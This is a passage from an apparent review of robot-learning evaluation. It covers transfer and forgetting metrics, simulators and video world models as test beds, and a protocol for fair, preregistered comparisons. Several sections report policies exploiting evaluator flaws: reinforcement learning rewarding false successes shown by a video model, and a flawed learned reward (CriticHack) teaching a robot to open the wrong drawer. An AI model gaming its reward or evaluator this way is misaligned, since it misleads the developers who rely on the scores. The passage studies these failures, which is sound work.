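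Outsiders cannot make this comparison when a company keeps its training data secret. They may not know whether the test was in the data. Test items have leaked into the training data of general-purpose language models, which now also control robots. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and answers from text benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking. A robot policy that outputs only movements cannot recite a test scene, so there is no equally simple way to check whether the scene was in its training data.

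One alternative is to test a model on material created after it. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), which evaluates models that generate videos of robots, tested Veo-3.1-Fast this way on 30 cases from a newer dataset. The average scores differed from the original ones by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it less likely that memorised recordings explain the original scores, but 30 cases is a small sample, and new recordings can closely resemble old ones.

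### Comparing learning curves with and without earlier practice

Transfer experiments usually compare two learning curves for the same task. One robot starts from scratch, with performance f_C(t), and the other has practised a related task, with performance f_E(t). Gorski and Laird examined two summaries of such a pair:

transfer ratio = ∫ f_E dt / ∫ f_C dt

transfer regret = ∫ (f_E − f_C) dt / [(p_max − p_min) · (t* − t₀)]

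The integrals run from the start t₀ to the end t*, and p_max and p_min are the best and worst performances observed. Unlike the regret defined earlier for a single curve, transfer regret is better when it is higher.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it needs to open a drawer:

| Episodes | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | −30 | −26 | −20 | −14 | −10 |
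| After practice on cupboards | −16 | −12 | −9 | −8 | −6 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an average score of −20 from scratch and −10 after practice. The transfer ratio is −10 / −20 = 0.5, which would normally mean that practice halved performance. The transfer regret is 10 / 24 = 0.42, which correctly shows a benefit.

The ratio depends on the constant that researchers add to make negative scores positive. Adding 30 to both curves gives 20/10 = 2.0, and adding 100 gives 90/80 = 1.13. The same experiment can therefore show a doubling or a 13% gain, while the transfer regret stays at 0.42.

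Transfer regret has its own faults. If the robot that learned from scratch had started at −54 instead of −30, the benefit of practice would be larger, but the transfer regret would fall to 13/48 = 0.27 because the range of scores would double. The measure also does not account for the room for improvement. With scores from 0 to 1, raising the average from 0.10 to 0.30 gives the same transfer regret as raising it from 0.75 to 0.95, although the second robot has eliminated most of its remaining failures.

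Gorski and Laird advise against both measures. They prefer to measure the percentage by which practice narrows the gap to a perfect learner's performance, or the average training time it saves. If the drawer takes at least five steps to open, practice reduces the average gap from 15 points to 5, or by 67%, whatever constant is added. Calculating this percentage requires knowing the best possible score, which is often hard to determine for a physical task.

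### Forward and backward transfer

When a robot learns several tasks in sequence, researchers test it on all the tasks learned so far after each stage. Let c(i, j) be the score on task i after training on task j, and s(i) the score of a robot trained on task i alone. With K tasks, the usual measures are

forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] Σ [c(i, i) − s(i)], summed over i = 2 to K

backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] Σ [c(i, K) − c(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to K − 1

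A negative backward transfer means forgetting. Here is an invented example with scores out of 100:

| Stage | Stacking | Hanging | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stacking | 90 | – | – |
| After hanging | 60 | 80 | – |
| After folding | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| Trained on that task alone | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Forward transfer is [(80 − 70) + (85 − 80)] / 2 = +7.5, so learning earlier tasks helped with later ones. Backward transfer is [(30 − 90) + (50 − 80)] / 2 = −45, so performance on earlier tasks fell as the robot learned later ones. The final average, 55, belongs in the report too, because a robot that scored 20 on every task and never changed would have a backward transfer of zero.

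In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to physical robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five one-arm tasks and, separately, on five two-arm tasks. They gave credit for completed steps. In one version, called *replay*, about a fifth of the training batches came from a small store of old demonstrations.

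| Training | Final average, one arm | Backward transfer, one arm | Final average, two arms | Backward transfer, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In sequence with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Forgetting on this scale is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study used only one training seed. The advantage of replay over training on all tasks together (joint training) is less certain. With one arm, it comes almost entirely from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33 and replay scored 100. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 95 and replay 97. With two arms, however, replay scored higher on every task.

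Forward transfer also depended on one task. It was +11.6 for one arm without replay, and nearly all of that must have come from folding a towel. The robot trained on that task alone scored only 52, which left room for improvement, while the other three tasks in the calculation either left almost no room or showed no improvement.

Increasing replay so that half the batches came from old demonstrations raised backward transfer to +8.7, but the robot learned new tasks less well. In a mixed sequence of all ten tasks, the standard amount of replay led to severe forgetting of the two-arm tasks. Zhu and colleagues then increased replay and favoured two-arm demonstrations, which brought average backward transfer to −2.7. Since they adjusted the method on this sequence, a new sequence would be a fairer test.

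*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about large pretrained policies and reports that replay sometimes even improved old skills. Zhu and colleagues object that the simulated tasks in such studies are often in the pretraining data, so a policy may keep a skill because it learned that skill before the experiment. They also object to scaling the robot's movements with statistics from the whole task sequence, because this gives the learner information about future tasks.

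Replay worked in both studies. A low score after sequential training does not necessarily mean that the robot has lost a skill. In the more optimistic study, knowledge of old tasks could survive inside the network even when performance fell. Measuring how many demonstrations the robot needs to regain its old score would help distinguish a lost skill from one that is only temporarily disrupted.

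## Simulators and video models as substitutes for robot trials

Measuring forgetting over a sequence of five tasks takes fifteen tests, or 750 trials at 50 per test, for a single training run. A simulator can run these trials without anybody resetting the scene and can give every policy exactly the same starting conditions, and it never wears out. The usefulness of the results depends on the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between performance in a simulator and on the physical robot.

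### An old argument about simulation

In 2000, many researchers believed that good experiments required physical robots. Bryson and colleagues listed three arguments for this view:

1. A simulator never contains the full complexity of the world. Its author has to decide what the problem is, and that decision largely determines the solution.
2. A simulator as complex as the world would cost more to build than a robot.
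3. Researchers who write their own simulator control both the problem and the solution, so they may deceive themselves or others.

Bryson and colleagues replied that the first and third arguments are much weaker if the simulator is a general test, built independently of any particular theory. Simulated experiments are easier to check than robot experiments because other laboratories can repeat them exactly, and a whole community can share the cost of a simulator. Robot experiments also simplify the world, because few laboratories can afford rich sensors or dexterous hands. The Khepera, a small robot popular for long experiments, gave nearly the same results as its simulator, which they took to mean that either the simulator was a valid test or the robot was not.

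The first argument has held up best. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned several generalist policies on LIBERO, a shared test of tabletop tasks. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on physical robots ranged from poor to good.

### Learning in a simulator and testing there

Balch's foraging robots learned in a simulator and then worked on a physical floor. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead used a simulator to test policies that had learned from physical robots.

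Simulated scores tend to err in opposite directions depending on where the policy was trained. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its faults, for instance by sliding along a wall that would stop a real robot, so its simulated score may be too high. A policy trained on real recordings has had no chance to learn such exploits, but simulated images are unfamiliar to it, so it may fail in the simulator at a task it can do on the robot.

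Li and colleagues wanted a simulator realistic enough that a policy with a higher real success rate would also have a higher simulated one, and they did not try to copy reality exactly.

### Comparing scores and ranks

To validate a simulator, researchers run the same policies in both settings. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all policies. The *Pearson correlation* is

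r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The Pearson correlation between real and simulated success rates equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. A simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1, so a high value does not mean that the simulated rates are accurate.

Li and colleagues also wanted a measure of wrong rankings that takes account of how much each mistake matters. Their *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, looks at each policy in turn, finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference among them. It then averages these differences over the N policies:

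MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better.

Here is an invented example with five policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 40% |
| D | 30% | 25% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

The correlation is 0.97. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10)/5 = 0.04. A developer who used this simulator to choose a policy would pick B instead of A and lose ten percentage points, even though the correlation and the MMRV both look excellent.

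The weak policies account for much of the agreement. Without D and E, the correlation for the same simulator falls to 0.79. The seven RoboArena policies allow a more extreme case, because six had similar average progress scores and the seventh scored far lower. If a simulator reversed the order of the top six by swapping their scores, but scored the seventh correctly, its correlation would still be 0.89 and its MMRV only 0.07.

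A correlation over a handful of policies is also imprecise. The usual 95% interval is

artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(N − 3)

converted back with the function tanh. For a correlation of 0.9, it runs from 0.09 to 0.99 with five policies and from 0.53 to 0.98 with eight. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the policies as a random sample of those the simulator will ever test. Researchers usually take whichever policies are available.

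### Hand-built scenes

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a collection of simulated scenes for two common robots. They matched the real robots' movements by replaying recorded commands and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. To match the appearance of the real scenes, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

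With six policies and three kinds of task on one of the robots, SIMPLER's results had an average correlation of 0.92 with real trials and an average MMRV of 0.06. Ranking the same policies by how closely they reproduced recorded movements, a test that needs no simulator, gave 0.31 and 0.38, so SIMPLER clearly predicted real performance better. But three of the six policies were checkpoints of RT-1, one of them from the very beginning of its training, and such a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

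Partial realism could make the ranking worse. On tasks with a drawer, matching the background, drawer and arm lowered the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.050, but matching only the background and drawer raised it to 0.142. Li and colleagues suspect that scenes whose parts did not fit together confused the policies. The comparison used only three policies, so a single changed ranking could have produced the difference.

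SIMPLER correctly predicted which of two policies would be more sensitive to the robot arm's appearance, which is stronger evidence for it than the correlations. In the simulator, Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the adjusted versions, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. Li and colleagues then wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

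A background photograph works only with a fixed camera, so it can't be used to test most recent policies, which also use a camera on the robot's wrist. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER's scores also no longer correlate strongly with the real-world performance of recent generalist policies.

### Scenes reconstructed from video

PolaRiS handles moving cameras by rebuilding the whole scene in three dimensions. A person films the scene for two to five minutes, and a program converts the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that a computer can draw from any angle. The program also derives solid surfaces for a physics simulator, and a separate model generates the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

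These scenes alone did not rank policies accurately. To find out why, Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts in the same trial. When a policy saw real images but the arm followed simulated motion, its performance did not drop. Performance fell by about 25% over three tasks when the policy saw simulated images and the arm moved as it would in reality, so the images were the main problem, at least for this policy.

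Training each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data improved the agreement between simulated and real results. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so nobody had to record demonstrations in the test scenes. Much longer training made the agreement worse again.

Jain and colleagues then compared the policies in six pairs of real and reconstructed scenes, running each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in its simulated reconstruction. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with progress scores from RoboArena.

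Agreement in all six scenes is encouraging, but the same few policies appeared in each. The paper describes four policies, and its list of settings seems to include a second version of one of them. One of the four, PaliGemma-binning, is apparently the RoboArena policy with the very low score. That score would raise the correlation even if the simulator did poorly at telling the other policies apart.

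The extra training also means the simulator tests a slightly altered copy of each policy. The ranking could change if this training helped some policies more than others. Outsiders also cannot retrain a policy that its developer keeps private. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick estimates during development but do not regard it as a full replacement for real trials, partly because simulators still handle soft objects and complicated contact badly.

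### Video models that predict what the robot would see

A video model can replace the physics simulator. It takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, and predicts the images that would follow. The policy uses these predicted images to choose its next movements, and the process repeats until a person or another model judges whether the robot has completed the task.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras on a two-armed robot. The team tested eight policy checkpoints on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each predicted attempt lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure. The predicted success rates ranked the checkpoints accurately but were too low.

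The team also edited the starting images to add distracting toys, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would do the most harm and distractors the least. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, but with so few conditions that means little by itself. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials to check the model's predictions.

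Video models are perhaps most useful for tests that would be dangerous on a real robot. In one predicted scene, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside. When the scenes were recreated with props, the physical robot made both mistakes. The model can therefore predict real dangers, but these tests don't measure how many it misses.

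#### Invented successes

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested a video model against LIBERO, where they could measure the correct success rates. They used the policy OpenVLA and added increasing amounts of random noise to its movements. The first row of the table is the simple average of four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the video model |
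|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the original policy and overestimated every noisy one. As Quevedo and colleagues report, it ranked the noisy policies correctly, but it put the slightly noisy version eight points ahead of the original when that version was actually almost 60 points behind. The eight-point lead is within the margin of error, but the model clearly did not reproduce the large difference.

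Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to show a false success when the robot's actions are unlike those in the model's training data, which included attempts by OpenVLA itself. For example, if a closing gripper nearly always lifts something in the training videos, the model may show a cup rising even when the gripper closes just beside it. These errors raise the scores of weak policies most, because weak policies make more movements that should fail.

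Other errors come from contact between objects. In WorldGym, the later name for Quevedo and colleagues' work, an orange disappeared during one attempt. In the Veo study, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Errors can also grow over a long attempt, since each prediction starts from earlier predicted images.

#### Newer comparisons with physical robots

Later WorldGym experiments used policies for physical robots, and Yang reports in *WorldGym* that success rates in the model correlated highly with real ones. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses a version of this test with three policies and 17 tasks, and calculates some correlations over all 51 policy-task combinations. Such a correlation can be high because success rates in the model are higher on easier tasks, even if they don't distinguish between the policies.

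Another system, WorldArena, produced much closer agreement. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, eight generalist policies made 4,188 simulated attempts, and their scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The formula above gives a 95% interval from 0.94 to almost 1. This is good evidence that the system can separate strong policies from weak ones, though RoboArena's data are not enough to rank policies with similar scores.

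The quality of the video model matters a great deal. In the PolaRiS experiments, the openly available model Ctrl-World had an MMRV of 0.22 and often produced impossible events when the robot touched objects. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven video models on eight tasks, with over 324,000 simulated attempts, and found that reliability depended on the training data, how the model received the robot's actions and its memory of earlier images.

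Good agreement with real trials for one set of policies may not extend to another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Language models such as GPT-6.2 Astra could well be misranked in this way, because they may move a robot quite differently from policies trained on demonstrations.

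### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Researchers do not have to choose between a few real trials and many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined the two in a method called SureSim. They ran n trials both on the robot and in a matching simulated scene, and another N trials only in simulation. The simplest version of the estimate is

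estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers the N extra simulated scores. In the second, Yᵢ is a real score and fᵢ is the simulated score from the matching scene. The second term measures the simulator's average error and corrects for it.

For instance, they tested the policy π₀ at putting various objects into a box. In 60 pairs, the average score was 0.825 on the robot and 0.820 in simulation. The 2,100 extra simulated objects had an average of 0.772, so the corrected estimate is

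0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777

The variance of this estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

With many simulated trials, the second part of the variance is close to zero. Real trials alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5, by the variance formula for paired trials. The table shows three of the experiments, each with 60 pairs.

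| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 5 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀ | 4 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀ | 3 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the second experiment, the standard error falls from √(0.138/60) = 0.048 to √(0.090/60) = 0.039. By this calculation, the method should save about 35% of the real trials. The reported saving is smaller because Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

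The third experiment left out the most difficult starting position. π₀ then had an average real score of 0.98, so the simulator had little variation to predict, and adding the simulator's results made the estimate less precise. The method still gives a valid interval in such a case, but no benefit. Comparing the two variances in a small set of pairs would show this before anyone builds thousands of simulated scenes.

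Adding simulated trials narrows the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real pairs. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

The correction also assumes that the paired and extra scenes come from the same range of conditions. In these experiments, the paired scenes used objects from a physical set of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra scenes used objects from a library of computer models. π₀'s simulated scores averaged 0.820 in the paired scenes and 0.772 in the extra ones, which suggests that the library objects were somewhat harder. If so, the estimate of 0.777 is about 0.05 too low for the physical objects, and running more of the extra simulations would not correct it.

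The correlations in the table are for one policy across many scenes, whereas those used to validate SIMPLER and PolaRiS are across several policies. A simulator may rank policies well but be unable to predict which objects a given policy will drop. It would then help a developer choose a policy but save few real trials with SureSim. AnyRank, by Badithela and colleagues, uses video-model predictions more cautiously when ranking policies, letting them guide the testing but not counting them as results.

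### Ranking learning speed

A simulator that ranks finished policies correctly may still be wrong about how fast they learned. Suppose three checkpoints from one training run have real success rates of 5%, 70% and 80%, and a simulator gives them 5%, 30% and 80%. The order is right, so the MMRV is zero, but the simulator shows most of the improvement coming after the second checkpoint, when most of it actually came before.

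This could easily happen in practice. In SIMPLER, an RT-1 checkpoint from 15% of the way through training had one of the two largest gaps between simulated and real success rates. Video models might instead make early checkpoints look too good, because the clumsy movements of half-trained policies resemble the noisy ones in the WorldGym experiment.

Simulating the learning itself raises further problems. Learning speed depends on how the robot explores, how often somebody resets the scene and how the learner copes with delays and worn parts, and a test of finished policies may reveal none of these effects. As and colleagues found that performance could collapse when a policy trained in simulation began learning on a physical robot, so the simulated learning curve poorly predicted performance after the transfer.

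A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning inside the WorldGym video model and evaluated them partly in the same model. If the model sometimes shows a success after a failed grasp, reinforcement learning may reward that grasp, and the grasp will also be scored as progress when the policy is tested in the same model. The study's tests on physical robot arms are therefore much better evidence of learning.

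To test whether a simulator predicts how fast methods learn, researchers would have to train several methods, several times each, both in the simulator and on physical robots, and compare how long each method takes to reach a given success rate. Five methods with five runs each would require 25 training runs on physical robots. The validation studies of SIMPLER, PolaRiS and Veo compared only trained policies and checkpoints.

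## A protocol for a fair comparison of learning robots

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two reinforcement-learning methods, A or B, is better at teaching a robot arm to plug a charger into a power strip. A fair comparison can follow eight steps.

1. State the claim in one sentence, with one main measure. An example is "after two hours of practice, method A gives a higher average success rate than method B". Without a stated claim, the researchers could later pick whichever measure favours their method.
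2. Name the robot, tasks and conditions that the claim covers, and draw the starting arrangements from them. Trials give little evidence about conditions they do not sample.
3. Write down the success criterion, the time limit, the main kinds of failure and the reasons for voiding a trial or a training run. Otherwise the researchers may settle unclear cases in favour of the method they prefer.
4. Give both methods the same resources, or report the differences. Extra data or tuning can otherwise pass for a better method.
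5. Train each method several times, alternating between the two, and keep every run. One run cannot show how much luck affects training, and alternating keeps wear on the robot from affecting one method more than the other.
6. Test all the final policies blind, from the same starting arrangements, in random order within each round. Neither the evaluator nor a change in the room can then easily favour one method.
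7. Analyse the results by the written plan, with one score per training run. All the trials of a policy share whatever luck it had in training.
8. Publish every trial, including failures, voided trials and abandoned training runs. Other researchers can then check the scores and see what the averages leave out.

### A design that takes 33 robot hours

Suppose we compare two methods, each with five training runs of two robot hours. Training then takes 20 hours. Each of the ten final policies gets 40 trials of two minutes, including the reset, which adds 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours, for a total of about 33 hours. The trials fit into 40 rounds of 20 minutes, and each round tests all ten policies from the same starting arrangement.

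Assume a mean success rate of about 0.7 and a between-run standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier examples. By the variance formula for training runs, the average for one method has a variance of 0.01/5 + 0.20/200 = 0.003. The difference between two methods has twice that variance, 0.006, and so a standard error of 0.077. With five runs per method, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of the usual 1.96, and the margin is

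2.31 × 0.077 = 0.18

The interval therefore extends about 18 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 25 points about four times in five, but would usually miss a difference of 10 points.

| Runs per method | Trials per policy | Robot hours | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 33 | ±18 |
| 5 | 80 | 47 | ±16 |
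| 7 | 40 | 47 | ±14 |
| 10 | 40 | 67 | ±12 |

Doubling the trials adds 13 hours and narrows the margin by only two points, whereas two more training runs per method would take the same time and narrow it by four. With five runs per method, even an unlimited number of trials would leave a margin of 15 points. Doubling the runs to ten reduces the margin to 12 points but doubles the time, and a margin of 10 points would take 13 runs per method and about 87 hours.

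Five runs is a reasonable minimum. In *CRAX*, the average interval shrank by more than half from two runs to three and by almost half from three to five, but runs after the fifth added little precision.

These margins depend heavily on the assumed variation between runs. If that variation were 25 points, as Cowling estimated for one set of SmolVLA policies, the same 33 hours would give a margin of 38 points. The margins also assume that the starting arrangement is drawn independently for every trial. If half the variation between trials came from the difficulty of the starts, giving all ten policies the same 40 starts would reduce the margin to 16 points without extra robot time.

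### Analysing the result

Here are invented results for the design with 40 trials per policy:

| Successes in 40 trials | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 34 | 31 | 28 | 36 | 26 | 77.5% |
| Method B | 27 | 22 | 31 | 19 | 26 | 62.5% |

Method A leads by 15 points. Pooling the trials compares 155 successes in 200 with 125 in 200 and gives a p-value of about 0.001. Welch's t-test on the ten run averages gives a p-value of about 0.06 and an interval from −1 to +31 points. The second analysis is the right one for a claim about methods, and it doesn't prove that A is better, though A is still the better bet for someone who must choose now.

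The researchers might now want to train two more policies with each method. Unless the plan allowed for this, the extra training would raise the false-positive rate in the same way as running extra trials after a near miss.

### Two studies on physical robots

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a flawed reward teaches a robot to open the wrong drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot's attempt. The researchers trained three policies on Robometer's scores and three on a signal that correctly reported whether the middle drawer was open. All the training took place in simulation, so repeating it used no robot time. A physical arm then ran each policy 40 times. Every round included one policy of each kind and the policy both had started from, in random order. The researchers fixed the main comparison before the first trial.

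The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and the others in 10.0%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rates were similar, 17.5% and 20.0%, and both were higher than the 10.8% before training, so a study that counted only successes would have missed the harm. This is a good reason to list kinds of failure in step 3.

An earlier version of the experiment had one training run per reward and 40 trials per policy. The wrong-drawer rates were 37.5% and 17.5%, a larger gap than in the later study, but neither differed significantly from the rate before training. The later study's three runs per reward are still too few for a reliable interval, but eight simulated runs per reward showed the same effect (p = 0.0002).

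*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses where a robot's next practice attempts start, favouring places where it has failed. The team tested it on inserting a pen, threading a nut onto a peg and routing a cable. For each round of testing, they chose 50 starting arrangements with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a range of positions more evenly than random draws. The operator set up each arrangement once per policy. The policies ran under anonymous labels that changed with each arrangement, and nobody opened the key until the session was over.

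The full version of the method ended 10 to 34 points ahead of an older one on the three tasks, and the team released video of all 2,550 test trials. They trained each policy for the physical robot only once, as they acknowledge, but used five seeds in simulation. A single run could have been lucky, although a lead on all three tasks makes that less likely.

### What to report, and a one-day version

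A laboratory with one robot may not be able to spare it for 33 hours. The laboratory could instead train each method once and run 60 trials of each policy, which takes eight hours. The table shows what to report for both versions and what the researchers can claim from each.

| Item | Full version | One-day version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Robot, task, range of starts and how they differ from training | Same |
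| Criteria | Success, time limit, retries allowed, reasons for voiding a trial | Same |
| Resources | Practice, demonstrations, human help, computation, settings tried | Same |
| Training runs | 5 per method, all listed | 1 per method |
| Trials | 40 per policy, 400 in all | 60 per policy, 120 in all |
| Testing | Dates, order, who knew which policy was running | Same |
| Result | Successes for each run, difference between methods | Successes for each policy, difference between policies |
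| 95% margin | ±18 points | ±16 points |
| Records | Video and score of every trial, voided trials, abandoned runs | Same |
| Claim allowed | On this robot and task, method A works better than method B | Under these conditions, this policy works better than that one |

The margins are similar, but the one-day margin leaves out variation between training runs, so it doesn't support claims about methods. An intermediate version, with three runs per method and 30 trials per policy, takes 18 hours and does support such claims, but its margin of 29 points means that it can detect only very large differences. If a laboratory can adopt only one safeguard, *PhAIL* suggests testing all the policies blind, in random order and in the same session.

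Several items in the table come from published recommendations. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to state when each policy was tested and whether the starting conditions resemble those in training. *Physical AI* adds that records must show retries and human assistance, because a success on the third attempt differs from one on the first. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) proposes a minimum record that includes any possible overlap between training and test material.

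Which count matters also depends on the claim. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), points out that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of different objects tested, not the number of trials. For example, forty trials with one new charger show little about chargers in general.

### Preregistration

The protocol works only if the plan came before the results. In *preregistration*, researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework, which adds a time stamp. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) recommends this for research on language processing. It also discusses *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist and can agree to publish the study whatever the results.

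Some robot-learning studies adopted preregistration in autumn 2026. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) registered all but one of its main comparisons, each with its threshold and analysis, before the evaluations were run, and labelled the exception as descriptive. The same researchers also published an earlier registered study in which their method and its controls differed by less than the preset thresholds.

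*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) lists its registered tests in order and says whether each passed. One test failed overall because the plan required a score of 0.8 for how well the theory ranked the success rates, but the theory scored 0.74. A reader who saw only the successful predictions would have thought more highly of the theory.

Plans often have to change. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) went through at least fifteen numbered amendments. One dealt with a simulator that reset the scene after 24 seconds. The controlling program did not detect the reset, so a long attempt could continue in a new scene. Before the next runs, the researchers registered an extra analysis that counted only successes before the reset. Readers can follow and judge such a change, but fifteen amendments leave more room for choices than one fixed plan.

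Even a careful plan can be ambiguous. The plan for *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) required a correction for multiple tests but left unclear whether one group of tests needed it. The researchers kept the plan in a dated internal record, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public time stamp.

These registered tests mainly used simulated tasks, where experiments are easy to repeat. On physical robots, deciding on the main comparison in advance, as Luo and colleagues did, is a smaller step that takes almost no extra work.

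### Replication, competitions and standards

A published plan does not prevent a result from depending on one laboratory's skill. Bryson and colleagues noted in 2000 that developers differ, and that a theory may appear superior because of good design by the people who hold it. Five training runs do not remove this effect if the same team prepared all of them.

Another team can test a result by repeating the experiment. *Reproducible Articles (R-Articles), Short Replication Articles (r-articles), Reply Articles* describes three linked kinds of paper that IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine has invited since September 2017. The first reports an experiment with everything others need to repeat it, including code and an exact description of the hardware. The second reports an attempt to repeat it, and in the third the original team replies. Reviewers assess reproducibility as well as the usual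 qualities, and the magazine quickly checks the data and code. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2018) described talks about awarding badges to reproducible papers and predicted that "a culture shift will be needed".

That shift is incomplete. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the robot benchmark The Colosseum used only one training seed and one evaluation seed for each baseline. Another benchmark, AutoEval, plots intervals without giving the formula, so readers cannot check them.

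Competitions make some of the steps compulsory. The REAL-I Challenge, held at a robotics conference in 2026, gave every team the same data budget, which satisfies part of step 4. *RoboDojo* shows that common hardware can give repeatable results. It tested three policies three times each on all 18 physical tasks, and the overall scores were stable, although results on single tasks varied more. This supports the test procedure but not any claim about learning methods, since the policies were the same each time.

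Formal standards cover less of the protocol. ISO 9283, the international standard for testing industrial robot arms, covers properties such as how precisely an arm returns to a commanded position, but has no procedure for comparing learning methods. NIST has developed task boards, on which robots assemble and insert standard parts. *PhAIL* observes that these boards and several competitions standardise the scoring of tasks but not the statistical analysis. A laboratory can therefore follow such a standard and still draw a conclusion from too few runs.

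### Objections to a fixed protocol

The most obvious objection is that repeated training and hundreds of trials favour rich laboratories. The Toyota study's 1,800 hardware trials would take 60 hours at two minutes each, and many of its tasks took longer. Cheaper hardware helps. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) ran about 30 trials for each policy and task on low-cost arms working in parallel. But at one station, a camera was misaligned for every policy except one, so that policy was tested under different conditions. Running all the policies in each round would have prevented this.

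Laboratories could also share the work. If five of them each trained both methods once and ran 40 trials of each policy, each would need less than seven robot hours. The margin would be about 22 points instead of 18, because the estimate of variation would rest on only five differences. It would be wider if A's advantage varied between sites, but the result would cover five robots and five rooms. This plan also avoids the need to reproduce one laboratory's conditions in another, which Atreya and colleagues consider extremely hard.

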